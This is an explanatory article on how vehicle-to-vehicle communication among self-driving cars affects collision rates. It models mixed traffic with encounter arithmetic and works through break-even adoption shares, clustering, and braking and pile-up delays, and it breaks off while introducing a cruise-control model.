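# Vehicle-to-vehicle communication among self-driving cars: its effect on collisions and on the adoption level at which roads become safer

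## What cars can tell each other, and what they know without it

Vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V) is the direct exchange of data by radio between nearby vehicles. A car with V2V broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking several times a second. Software in any other car with a compatible radio can use this data to work out whether the two are on course to collide. V2V is one form of V2X (vehicle-to-everything), which also covers links with roadside equipment, pedestrians, cyclists and networks, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (C-ITS)* by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry body.

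Driving itself and being connected are separate properties, and a car may have either, both or neither. A self-driving car drives with no human on standby, within the conditions its makers designed it for. The best-known self-driving cars are those of Waymo, an American company, which had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver by early 2026. Waymo's description of its newest system (2026) lists cameras, lidar, radar and microphones, but no V2V radio. In Europe, manufacturers have sold more than 2 million vehicles with one type of V2V radio, according to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026), and these are ordinary cars with a person at the wheel. A car with both properties is a connected self-driving car, which many papers abbreviate to "CAV". Some papers use the label loosely for any self-driving car,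 so a finding about CAVs is not always about radio.

Many human-driven cars also have driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, which helps a driver who remains in charge.

### What human drivers exchange

Drivers already signal to one another, but their signals carry little information. Brake lights show that a car is slowing but usually not how hard. An indicator shows that a car is going to turn, if the driver remembers to use it. A horn conveys little more than alarm. At low speed, people use gestures and eye contact to settle who goes first, which is impossible with a car that has nobody at the wheel. One proposed substitute is a display on the outside of the car. *How to Design the eHMI of AVs for Urgent Warning* reports an experiment on such displays in which participants watched videos from one driver's seat and moved a slider to show how willing they were to stop as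 a second car became involved.

All these signals except the horn require a clear view, and a person then has to react to them. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for American road-safety staff, divides the reaction into four stages: detecting an object, identifying it, deciding what to do, and starting to do it. The reaction time depends mostly on whether the driver expects the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) quotes estimates from a much-used review: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully anticipates, 1.25 seconds for something common but unexpected, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in 1.25 seconds.

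Accident reconstruction experts assume a braking reaction time of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, while road designers allow 2.5 seconds, which *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* describes as deliberately cautious rather than typical. There may be no single right figure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites evidence from everyday driving that people brake when the vehicle ahead looms large enough, or when enough evidence of danger has built up, rather than after a fixed delay. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) also notes that people respond faster when a dangerous situation develops faster. A simulation that gives every human driver a reaction time of 2.5 seconds will therefore make almost any technology look good by comparison.

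### What a self-driving car sees for itself

Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radars and a set of microphones on its sixth-generation car, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. The cameras pick up colour and detail, such as traffic lights and signs. Lidar builds a three-dimensional picture from reflected laser beams, which gives accurate distances in the dark. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and copes better with rain and snow. The microphones pick up sirens. The 500 metres is Waymo's own figure for an expensive sensor suite. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) assume a range of 120 metres for ordinary driver-assistance sensors in their modelling for *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*.

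Computers can also react faster than people. A team that built a driverless car for a 2025 student competition measured 277 milliseconds from sensing to action. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) compares this with typical human reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds at the wheel. A competition course is much simpler than a city street, so the number is only a rough guide to how fast a road car can react.

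Longer sensor range and faster reactions do not help with something hidden from view. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation notice from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA (2026)). In a statement carried by FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*, Waymo said its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

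Radio can get around some obstacles of this kind. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) proposed requiring V2V in all new cars, a plan the agency dropped in 2023. The proposal gave three main technical reasons. Radio reached 300 metres or more, nearly double the range of some sensors at the time. It worked around corners and through other vehicles. It also carried information that no outside sensor can detect directly, such as whether the driver ahead is pressing the brake pedal. The range argument is now weak, at least for cars with sensors like Waymo's, but the other two still hold.

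### One message, from sensing to use

The routine European status message is an example of V2V in practice. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, defines it in the standard *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026).

The sending car estimates its own position and motion, and at least every 100 milliseconds its software checks how much these have changed since the last message. It sends a new message if the car has turned by more than 4 degrees, moved more than 4 metres, or changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. If none of these happens within a second, it sends one anyway. Messages must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, so the often-quoted rate of ten a second is a maximum, and the software sends fewer when the radio channel is crowded. A car cruising at 50 km/h takes nearly 0.3 seconds to cover 4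 metres, so it sends about three messages a second. If it brakes hard, its speed changes by more than the threshold within a tenth of a second, and the rate rises to ten a second. The American counterpart, the Basic Safety Message, is also sent up to ten times a second, according to an NHTSA factsheet.

Each message carries the time, the car's position and motion, its dimensions and type, and which of its systems are active. The American proposal added brake status and a predicted path but excluded anything that would identify the owner. The software must assemble each message in less than 50 milliseconds. A digital signature lets the receiver check that the sender has a valid certificate, but it doesn't ensure that the message arrives. Cars within direct radio range receive the broadcast, and under the standard, they may not relay it.

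Software in the receiving car places the sender on a map of the surroundings, compares the two cars' movements and estimates the risk of a collision. If a person is driving, the car warns them with a sound or a message on a screen. In a self-driving car, the estimate can go straight to the software that controls the brakes.

A sudden event gets a message of its own. In the simulations by Lucas-Estañ and colleagues, hard braking automatically triggers a warning, which takes 10 milliseconds to generate and at most another 100 to arrive. What this is worth is easiest to see with three cars in a line on a motorway. The first brakes hard, and the driver of the third cannot see it because the second is in the way. Without radio, the third driver can respond only after the second has responded. The researchers assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds for an unaided driver and 0.75 seconds for one who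 gets an alert, plus 0.1 seconds for driver-assistance sensors to notice the braking. From those assumptions the delays follow:

| What the cars carry | Delay before the third driver brakes | Distance covered meanwhile at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 s | 181 m |
| Driver assistance in the second and third | 1.7 s | 61 m |
| V2V radio in the first and third | 0.76–0.86 s | 27–31 m |

The delay in the first row is long largely because it uses road designers' cautious figure of 2.5 seconds per driver; with 1.25 seconds per driver, it would be 2.5 seconds. More importantly, all three rows assume human drivers. If the second and third cars drove themselves and each took 277 milliseconds to act, the delay without radio would be about 0.55 seconds. A radio warning would cut that by roughly 0.2 seconds, or 7 metres at the same speed. This is a worthwhile margin in an emergency, and it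 would increase with a longer line of cars, but a human driver gains far more.

Two types of radio can carry these messages, one derived from Wi-Fi and the other from mobile-phone technology (cellular V2X), and neither can decode the other's signals. The 2 million European cars use the Wi-Fi type, while Todisco and colleagues report that the United States and China are settling on cellular.

### Status, perception and intention

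V2V messages vary widely in how much they convey. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (2018) set out a three-level roadmap that starts with status data, adds sensor data, and ends with data on intentions and coordination. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of cooperative driving, sorts messages in much the same way.

A status message gives the sending vehicle's position and whether it is braking. It describes only that vehicle, so both cars need a radio, and the messages don't reveal a pedestrian without one. Broadcasting its own position would not have helped the SUV in Santa Monica detect the child.

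At the level of perception, which engineers call cooperative perception, a car broadcasts a list of the objects its sensors have found, such as a cyclist, with the type and position of each and often its speed. Other cars add these objects to their own picture of the road. A vehicle with a clear view of the child could in principle have warned the Waymo. Todisco and colleagues expect most pedestrians and cyclists to remain without radios. They also point out that this level is less sensitive to how many vehicles have V2V, because one equipped car can report many unequipped ones. Each reported object adds about 13 bytes of radio traffic, and in a jam dozens of cars may all be reporting the same neighbours. A draft revision of the European standard from early 2026 would therefore have cars give the most important objects, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, priority over objects such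 as a parked car.

Sharing intentions is the most demanding level. A car broadcasts the path it plans to take and may also negotiate with other cars, for example by agreeing to let one in. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated this for lane changes on a motorway. A car that needs to change lanes sends a request every 100 milliseconds. If a car in the next lane accepts within a second, it slows gently to open a gap, and the first car keeps sending confirmations until the lane change is over. When cars assumed that their neighbours would hold a constant speed, 57% of the agreed lane changes succeeded in lighter traffic and 41% in denser traffic. When cars shared their intentions, 85% and 79% succeeded. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of sharing, because constant speed is about the crudest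 prediction available and the simulation gave cars near-perfect knowledge of the plans around them. The failures were lane changes that a car abandoned or did not finish in time, not crashes, so the experiment is good evidence that sharing plans improves coordination but only indirect evidence that it would reduce collisions.

### Collisions, conflicts and encounters

Collisions are rare per kilometre driven and therefore slow to study, so researchers often count near misses, or conflicts, instead. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites earlier work that used near-crashes in this way. Conflicts are usually identified by time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car approaching a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and many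 studies count a conflict when the time falls below about that limit. The limit suits human drivers, who need most of that time to react to a surprise. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds may be in much less danger in the same situation, so the same number of conflicts need not mean the same number of collisions for human drivers and computers.

The share of traffic is the fraction of vehicles on the road that drive themselves, or that carry some other technology in question; papers call it the penetration rate. An encounter is any occasion when two vehicles could collide. A road with both human and self-driving cars has three kinds of encounter, each with its own collision rate: human with human, self-driving with human (a mixed encounter), and self-driving with self-driving. Only two connected self-driving cars can use the full range of V2V, up to shared intentions and agreements. Connected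 cars with human drivers can send status messages and receive warnings, but a car without a radio can do neither.

Whether V2V among self-driving cars would make roads safer thus depends on how low the collision rate could go between self-driving cars that communicate, and on how that lower rate would change the share of traffic they must reach before total collisions fall. A very low rate between self-driving cars does not guarantee an early fall in the total, because while these cars are scarce, nearly every vehicle they meet has a human driver.

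## How the mix of cars on the road sets the number of collisions

A collision between vehicles involves two of them, and the number of pairs of each kind is not proportional to the number of cars. The economists Steven Levitt and Jack Porter worked out the arithmetic in the 1990s for a different problem. Every view about self-driving cars in mixed traffic depends on this arithmetic, even when its supporters don't state it.

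### Drinking drivers

Police records show how many drivers in fatal crashes had been drinking, but not how many others had been drinking and got home safely, which is needed to calculate a drinking driver's risk. Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Estimating the Effect of Alcohol on Driver Risk*, estimated both the missing number and the risk from crash records alone, using crashes between two cars.

Suppose that 10% of the drivers on the road have been drinking, and that they mix evenly with everyone else. When two cars meet, the chance that both drivers have been drinking is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance that both are sober is 81%, and the other 18% of meetings are mixed, with one drinker and one sober driver. These shares follow the binomial distribution. If the share of drinkers doubles to 20%, mixed meetings rise from 18% to 32%, but meetings between two drinkers quadruple to 4%. So if records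 contain many mixed crashes and very few between two drinkers, there must be few drinkers on the road, each of them very dangerous.

Levitt and Porter made five assumptions. There are two types of driver, the types mix evenly, one driver's error causes each crash, one crash does not affect the odds of another, and drinkers are more likely to make the error. If a drinker is θ times as likely as a sober driver to make a fatal error, it follows that

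(mixed crashes)² ÷ (drinker–drinker crashes × sober–sober crashes) = θ + 2 + 1/θ

and the number of drinkers on the road cancels out. The two economists had records of more than 40,000 fatal two-car crashes in the United States from 1983 to 1993, all between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. Both drivers had been drinking in 13.7% of them, one driver in 53.4% and neither in 32.9%. Those percentages make the left-hand side 6.3, which gives a θ of about 4.

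That is too low, because drinkers do not mix evenly with other drivers across a whole country and a whole night, but are concentrated at weekends, after closing time and on roads near bars. This produces more crashes between two drinkers or two sober drivers than the binomial predicts, and fewer mixed ones, which lowers the estimate of θ. When Levitt and Porter assumed even mixing only within a single state, year and hour, and treated weekend nights separately, their estimate doubled to 8. The final version, Levitt and Porter (2001), *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, put the risk at 7 times that of a sober driver for anyone who had been drinking and 13 times for the legally drunk. Levitt also used the method to estimate that drinkers made up to 25% of drivers between 1 and 3 a.m., according to Harms (2002), *New study by economist Levitt determines risks of fatal crashes*.

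### The same arithmetic for self-driving cars

If self-driving cars make up a share p of traffic and mix evenly with human-driven cars, then a fraction (1−p)² of encounters are between two human-driven cars, 2p(1−p) are between one of each, and p² are between two self-driving cars. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) starts from the same three fractions.

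| Self-driving share of traffic | Human with human | Mixed | Self-driving with self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Mixed encounters are most common at 50%, though whether collisions also peak there is a matter of dispute. To get from encounters to collisions, multiply each fraction by its own collision rate: h for human with human, m for mixed and a for self-driving with self-driving. The average collision rate over all encounters is then

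R(p) = (1−p)²h + 2p(1−p)m + p²a

The examples below set h to 1, so an R of 1 means the roads are as dangerous as all-human ones. All values of h, m and a in this section are illustrative, not measured.

This formula makes fewer assumptions than Levitt and Porter's method. It assumes that cars mix evenly and that the rates are fixed, but not that crashes are independent. If a faulty software update caused a hundred collisions in one afternoon, yearly totals would vary more, but the long-run average would still follow from the three rates, as long as a and m included such events.

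What happens when the first self-driving cars arrive depends on the slope of R at p = 0. Differentiating gives

R′(p) = −2(1−p)h + 2(1−2p)m + 2pa

and at p = 0 this is 2(m−h). The rate a has dropped out. The top row of the table shows why: when one car in a hundred drives itself, almost 2% of encounters have changed from human with human to mixed, but only one in ten thousand is between two self-driving cars. Whether the first self-driving cars make roads safer therefore depends on how they fare with human drivers, and V2V among themselves, however good, can't change the answer.

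There is a threshold for V2V to shift only if m exceeds h. If m is below h, collisions fall as soon as the first self-driving car joins the road. If m equals h and a is below h, the curve starts flat and then falls. Neither case has a threshold, because R is an average of h, m and a and cannot rise above h unless m or a does.

### Where the mixed rate comes from

It isn't obvious that m could exceed h if self-driving cars are good drivers. In Levitt and Porter's model, the chance of a crash in any encounter is the sum of the two drivers' error rates. The mixed rate is then exactly halfway between the other two, (h+a)/2. With that value of m, the squared terms in the formula cancel and leave

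R(p) = (1−p)h + pa

which is a straight line from h down to a. Each extra self-driving car helps as much as the one before.

The same linear relationship appears in NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016), which accompanied the 2017 V2V proposal. The agency estimated how much fully automated cars might reduce the number of intersection crashes that V2V warnings could prevent. It assumed that p² of crashes involve two automated cars and 2p(1−p) involve one, and it split the blame for mixed crashes evenly between the two vehicles. Automated cars could therefore prevent at most half of the mixed crashes. If they eliminate a fraction E of the crashes they would otherwise cause, a fraction 1 − pE of all crashes remains. The agency set E at 100% to show the largest possible effect, and called this assumption unrealistically optimistic.

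Levitt and Porter also considered a model in which both drivers must make a mistake for a crash to happen. The mixed rate is then the geometric mean √(ha), which is lower still. But under that model their ratio of crash counts would always be 4, which the data on drinking drivers ruled out. In a more plausible variation, one driver makes the mistake and the other has a chance to avoid the crash. The mixed rate could then be well below the halfway value if self-driving cars brake quickly for other people's mistakes.

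So m is below h in all these models, as long as a self-driving car makes fewer errors than a person and is no worse at avoiding other people's errors. For m to exceed h, the mixing itself has to add danger. For example, a self-driving car might stop where no human would, and the driver behind might not expect it. A later section examines crash records for evidence of this.

The simple models also link a and m, since a car that makes fewer errors is safer around all other cars. V2V weakens that link, because agreements between two connected self-driving cars lower a but do not change m. The rest of the arithmetic therefore treats the two rates as independent.

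### If mixed encounters are more dangerous

Suppose that m exceeds h but a is below h. Collisions rise at first and later fall, as self-driving cars increasingly meet each other. Setting R′(p) to zero gives the turning point:

turning point = (m−h) / (2m−h−a)

Setting R(p) equal to h gives the break-even share, where collisions are back to the all-human level:

break-even share = 2(m−h) / (2m−h−a)

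This is always twice the turning point, because the curve is a parabola, symmetrical about its peak. It is below 100% whenever a is below h. Both formulas contain a, unlike the starting slope, so communication between self-driving cars can change both values.

With h = 1 and m = 1.2, a mixed encounter is 20% more dangerous than one between two human drivers. The table shows the results for several values of a.

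| Rate between self-driving cars (a) | Turning point | Break-even share | Collisions at the peak, relative to all-human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 67% | 1.067 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 44% | 1.044 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 31% | 1.031 |
| 0 | 14% | 29% | 1.029 |

If V2V reduced a from 0.8 to 0.1, which would be a remarkable achievement, the break-even share would fall from 67% to 31%. Reducing a from 0.1 to zero would lower the share by only another 2 percentage points. Even if self-driving cars never collided with each other, they would still have to reach 29% of traffic before roads were safer than before. With even mixing, better coordination among self-driving cars cannot lower this minimum, because it comes entirely from the mixed encounters. The minimum rises quickly with m, to 50% at m = 1.5 and 67% at m = 2.

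Lowering m reduces the break-even share more effectively than lowering a. If a stays at 0.8 and m falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the break-even share falls from 67% to 33%, nearly as far as it would with the very large cut in a. If m falls to 1, the threshold disappears. The value of a is an average over all pairs of self-driving cars, so if cars from rival fleets could not communicate, encounters between them would keep a above its value for the best pairs.

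In all these examples, the temporary rise in collisions peaks at between 3% and 7%. A rise that small could easily go unnoticed in the normal variation of crash statistics, but it would still mean extra collisions over the years it takes self-driving cars to pass the break-even share.

### If mixed encounters are safer

Suppose that m = 0.5, meaning a self-driving car is half as likely to collide with a human driver as another human driver is. Suppose also that a = 0.3 without V2V, and that V2V cuts it by 90%, to 0.03.

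| Self-driving share of traffic | R without V2V (a = 0.3) | R with V2V (a = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.508 |
| 90% | 0.343 | 0.124 |

When self-driving cars make up 10% of traffic, they reduce collisions by almost a tenth, and V2V adds about a quarter of a percentage point to that reduction. At 50%, V2V adds nearly 7 points. At 90%, it removes almost two-thirds of the collisions that would remain without it. The gain from V2V is p² times the reduction in a, so it is tiny at first and grows quickly as p rises.

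Reducing m lowers collisions by 2p(1−p) times the size of the reduction. When self-driving cars make up 10% of traffic, this is 18 times the effect of an equal reduction in a. At that point, cutting m from 0.5 to 0.45 would prevent over three times as many collisions as cutting a from 0.3 to 0.03. Equal reductions in m and a have the same effect when self-driving cars reach two-thirds of traffic, and after that reducing a has the larger effect. For most of the transition, an engineer would therefore choose to improve how self-driving cars behave around human drivers rather than how they coordinate with each other, unless better coordination was much cheaper or offered a much larger improvement.

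### What clustering changes

The analysis of drinking drivers depended most on the assumption that they mix evenly with other drivers, and self-driving cars are also unlikely to be spread evenly through traffic. Self-driving taxi fleets operate in some cities and not others. Within a city, the taxis may gather around stations and airports, and some motorways might have a lane reserved for self-driving cars.

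Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, describe clustering with a single number, c. They build a line of traffic one car at a time, and the type of each car depends on the type of the one before it. If one car is self-driving, the chance that the next one is too is p + c(1−p), where p is the share of self-driving cars. When c is 0, the types are in random order. When c is 1, each car is followed by another of its own type, so in a long line the two types are rarely next to each other. When c is negative, the types tend to alternate, but c can't go far below 0 if one type is scarce. At a 10% share, the lowest possible value is about −0.11, because at that point every self-driving car has human drivers on both sides.

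Multiplying by p gives the share of encounters between two self-driving cars:

p² + c·p(1−p)

The share of encounters between two human drivers rises by the same amount, to (1−p)² + c·p(1−p), and the mixed share falls to 2(1−c)p(1−p). When self-driving cars are 10% of traffic and c = 0.4, pairs of self-driving cars make up 4.6% of encounters instead of 1%, and mixed encounters fall from 18% to 10.8%.

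The starting slope is now

2(m−h) − c(2m−h−a)

and it does contain a. If self-driving cars travel in groups, the very first ones already meet each other often enough for their behaviour together to count. When m exceeds h and a is below h, the slope is negative, and roads become safer from the first car, once c is greater than 2(m−h)/(2m−h−a). That is the same fraction as the break-even share under random mixing. If self-driving cars would need 31% of traffic to break even when scattered at random, then they need no minimum share at all when c exceeds 0.31.

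With less clustering than that, the break-even share comes down but does not vanish. If B is its value under random mixing, the new value is (B−c)/(1−c). For the earlier example with m = 1.2, this gives:

| Clustering (c) | Break-even share, a = 0.8 | Break-even share, a = 0.1 | Break-even share, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 31% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 44% | none needed | none needed |

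Clustering therefore removes the 29% floor and makes V2V useful at a much lower level of adoption. With c = 0.4, self-driving cars would still have to reach 44% of traffic before roads became safer if coordination were weak (a = 0.8), but strong coordination would make roads safer from the start.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, a single c is a simplification, because a lane reserved for self-driving cars changes which cars follow each other but has little effect on which cars meet at junctions. Second, grouping cars may also change how they drive. Lyu and colleagues studied the effect of clustering on traffic flow rather than collisions, using car-following behaviour calibrated to recorded journeys. In most of the conditions they examined, self-driving cars were more prone than human-driven ones to amplify slow changes in the speed of the vehicle ahead, and groups of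 self-driving cars compounded this into stronger stop-and-go waves. A value of a measured on scattered pairs might therefore not hold in a long string of self-driving cars.

Manufacturers might also respond to separate lanes by making self-driving cars less safe. Di and colleagues modelled human drivers and a car maker who each weigh the cost of taking care against the cost of crashes. When self-driving cars had their own lanes, the maker no longer had to worry about human drivers and chose a lower level of safety. When fewer than about 60% of cars were self-driving, the total crash rate was higher with separate lanes than with mixed traffic. The 60% figure depends on the parameters chosen for the model, so it is of little use as a forecast. But the model does show that the rate of crashes between self-driving cars can go up when crashes with human drivers stop mattering to the manufacturer.

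### Crashes that involve only one vehicle

The pair model leaves out crashes in which a car hits a tree, a pedestrian or nothing. In the United States in 2024, collisions between motor vehicles accounted for 71% of crashes but 43% of deaths, according to the National Safety Council's *Type of Crash* page. Pedestrians were 18% of the 39,254 people killed, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute.

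These crashes need no second vehicle, so their number is simply proportional to how many cars of each type are on the road. Let u be the rate for human drivers and v the rate for self-driving cars, both on the same scale as h. The total is then

T(p) = R(p) + (1−p)u + pv

and its starting slope is 2(m−h) + (v−u). If self-driving cars are better than people at staying on the road and avoiding pedestrians, v is less than u and the extra term pulls the total down from the first car.

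How much this matters depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths. With h = 1, the American proportions give a u of about 0.41 for crashes and 1.33 for deaths. If self-driving cars have half as many single-vehicle and pedestrian crashes as human drivers, the break-even share for crashes in the unfavourable example (m = 1.2, a = 0.1) falls from 31% to 15%. Deaths have no break-even share because they fall from the start, and they would do so even if v were only about 30% below u. Total crashes could therefore rise for a while as total deaths fell. The example assumes that mixed encounters are 20% more dangerous for fatal collisions as well as for minor ones, which need not be true.

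V2V also has a small effect on this term. Cooperative perception may help a car avoid a hidden pedestrian, and this will happen more often as more cars share what they see, so v itself would fall as p rose.

### Rates that change as the mix changes

So far h, m and a have been constants. In practice, people may drive differently near self-driving cars, and their driving may change again as they get used to these cars.

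There is good evidence that human drivers already treat self-driving and human-driven cars differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings made by Waymo cars to compare 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of the others, and a difference of similar size remained after matching for speed. Drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or they may be correctly judging that it brakes reliably. Either way, it's not clear that this raises m, because gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), and in 91% of the cut-ins ahead of it the two cars were not closing on each other.

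Studies have reached different results on how people drive behind a self-driving car. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) cites a field experiment in which people drove more smoothly and had a lower estimated crash risk behind a self-driving car than behind a human-driven one. The experiment had only nine drivers, too few to settle the question. Alhuraish and colleagues cite other work that found shorter gaps and more variable speeds behind self-driving cars.

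The formula's accuracy depends on whether these habits change as p rises. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 people in a driving simulator with automated trucks at four levels between 20% and 80%. The drivers kept further back from trucks than from other vehicles. As trucks became more common, people spent more of their time behind one, but their distance from each kind of vehicle stayed the same, as fixed values of h and m would imply. However, the drivers had only one simulator session to adapt, and the automated vehicles were trucks rather than cars.

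Over years, incentives might matter more than habits. In the main version of Di and colleagues' model, human drivers take less care around self-driving cars as these become more common, up to a share of about 70%. The manufacturer also makes its cars safer, because having more of them on the road exposes it to more crash costs. The second effect is larger, so m falls over that range, and total crashes fall throughout. When the researchers had the manufacturer care much more about the cost of sensors than about crashes, roads became less safe at shares up to about 40%. They thought this case might be unrealistic, but it shows that m can exceed h because the self-driving cars are less safe, even if drivers and cars don't misunderstand each other.

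Traffic may also grow. NHTSA noted in 2016 that driverless taxis might cover more distance than privately owned cars. R is the number of collisions per encounter, and the number of encounters on a given road rises roughly with the square of the number of vehicles, so 5% more traffic means about 10% more encounters. If these taxis add trips rather than replace them, and traffic grows by 5%, R has to fall by about 10% to keep the number of collisions from rising.

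A change in m as p rises does not affect the starting slope, because there are hardly any mixed encounters at first. A change in h matters at once, because nearly every encounter is then between two humans. The slope becomes 2(m−h) plus the rate at which h changes as the first self-driving cars arrive. Self-driving cars could plausibly lower h by smoothing traffic. *A multi-class non-local macroscopic model with time delay* (2025) cites experiments in which self-driving cars could damp stop-and-go waves at about 5% of traffic if they were evenly spaced; more were needed otherwise. Smoother traffic should mean fewer rear-end collisions between human drivers, although the experiments studied flow rather than crashes. With m = 1.2, a 2% fall in h by the time self-driving cars reach 5% of traffic would roughly cancel the harm from mixed encounters. Spacing the cars evenly would prevent the clustering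 that makes V2V useful early, so a fleet operator could not get the full benefit of both.

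## The case that communicating cars would rarely hit each other

The arithmetic so far has taken the collision rate between two self-driving cars, a, as given. Supporters of V2V argue that it could be close to zero. In *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out that the 94% of crashes caused by human error, which self-driving cars are popularly expected to eliminate, include those in which a driver wrongly guessed what someone else would do. They also cite an estimate that overt errors, such as drunk driving and breaking traffic rules, account for only about half of crashes. In many of the others, a driver didn't know what was behind an obstacle or what another car was about to do, which a radio message might have told them even though better sensors would not have.

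The other half also includes crashes in which drivers failed to notice something in plain view. Good sensors would prevent those, so fewer than half of crashes require communication between cars to prevent. The share is probably still large. In the United States, 19% of crashes are between vehicles on crossing paths, and another 12% involve lane changes.

### Braking

Suppose that two cars travel at the same speed and have equally good brakes. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car does the same after a delay. Both then take the same distance to stop, so the rear car needs only enough room for the distance it covers during the delay:

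gap = speed × delay

The safe-gap formula that Shetty and colleagues use reduces to this when speeds and brakes are equal. If the gap is too short, the delay also limits how hard the cars hit. While the rear car has yet to brake, the front car loses 8 metres per second of speed every second, assuming good brakes on a dry road. The difference in speed can therefore never exceed 8 m/s² times the delay. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), this gives:

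| How the rear car learns of the braking | Delay | Gap needed | Highest possible impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprised human driver sees it | 1.5 s | 45 m | 43 km/h |
| On-board sensors detect it | 0.3 s | 9 m | 9 km/h |
| A radio message reports it | 0.1 s | 3 m | 3 km/h |

The figure for radio is optimistic because it allows almost no time for the receiving car's software and brakes to respond. Even so, replacing the person with a computer saves 36 metres, while adding radio saves only another 6.

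Real cars do not have equal brakes. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 6, the rear car needs a further

(30² ÷ 2) × (1/6 − 1/8) ≈ 19 m

With radio, the delay accounts for only 3 metres of the total 22-metre gap. The other 19 metres depend on tyres, brakes and loads, so a faster message can't reduce them.

Cars could reduce the problem by reporting how hard they can brake as well as when they are braking. Without such reports, each car has to leave enough room in case the one ahead has excellent brakes. With them, a heavily loaded car would leave the extra 19 metres only behind a car that could outbrake it. The cars could also change places so that the one with better brakes was behind. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the rear car would then come only about 12 centimetres closer before its speed fell below that of the car in front.

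### Pile-ups

All these gaps are based on the front car taking some distance to stop. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car behind needs its full braking distance, which is 56 metres from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. Few drivers leave that much room, so the first follower will probably crash. How many more crash depends on how fast the warning travels back along the line.

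If each car reacts only to the one directly ahead, the delays add up, as in the earlier three-car example, so the fifth car back starts to brake after five delays. With radio, every car in range starts to brake after one. Cars further back have more road in front of them, so at some point one of them can stop in time. The table shows how many followers crash before one can stop, assuming the cars are evenly spaced and the wreck does not move.

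| Gap between cars | Human drivers, 1.5 s each | Sensors, 0.3 s each | Radio, 0.1 s for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | No car stops in time | 1 | 1 |
| 30 m | No car stops in time | 2 | 1 |
| 15 m | No car stops in time | 9 | 3 |

The column for human drivers is a worst case, because real pile-ups end when someone has left a longer gap or can see past the car in front, as people often can. The other two columns are more informative. Radio hardly changes the number of crashes when self-driving cars keep the gaps that cautious people keep, but it prevents six out of nine when the gap is half a second. So the accumulated delay matters most to cars that follow closely, and close following is what some operators would like to use V2V for.

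### Following in a line

Most braking is gentle, but it can still cause a traffic jam or a rear-end collision further back if each car slows by more than the one ahead. If one car slows by 2 m/s and each car behind it slows by 10% more than the car it follows, the tenth follower slows by more than 5 m/s and the twentieth by more than 13 m/s. If each car instead slows by 10% less, the tenth follower slows by only 0.7 m/s. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass along it, and unstable if they grow.

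Adaptive cruise control, found in many ordinary cars, measures the distance to the car ahead with radar or another sensor and adjusts speed to keep a target gap. The software detects braking by comparing successive distance measurements, which takes time. Cooperative adaptive cruise control receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio and uses it to adjust speed before the gap has changed, which engineers call feed-forward control. It can also receive messages from cars further ahead.

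A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that the cruise control sets

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − target gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

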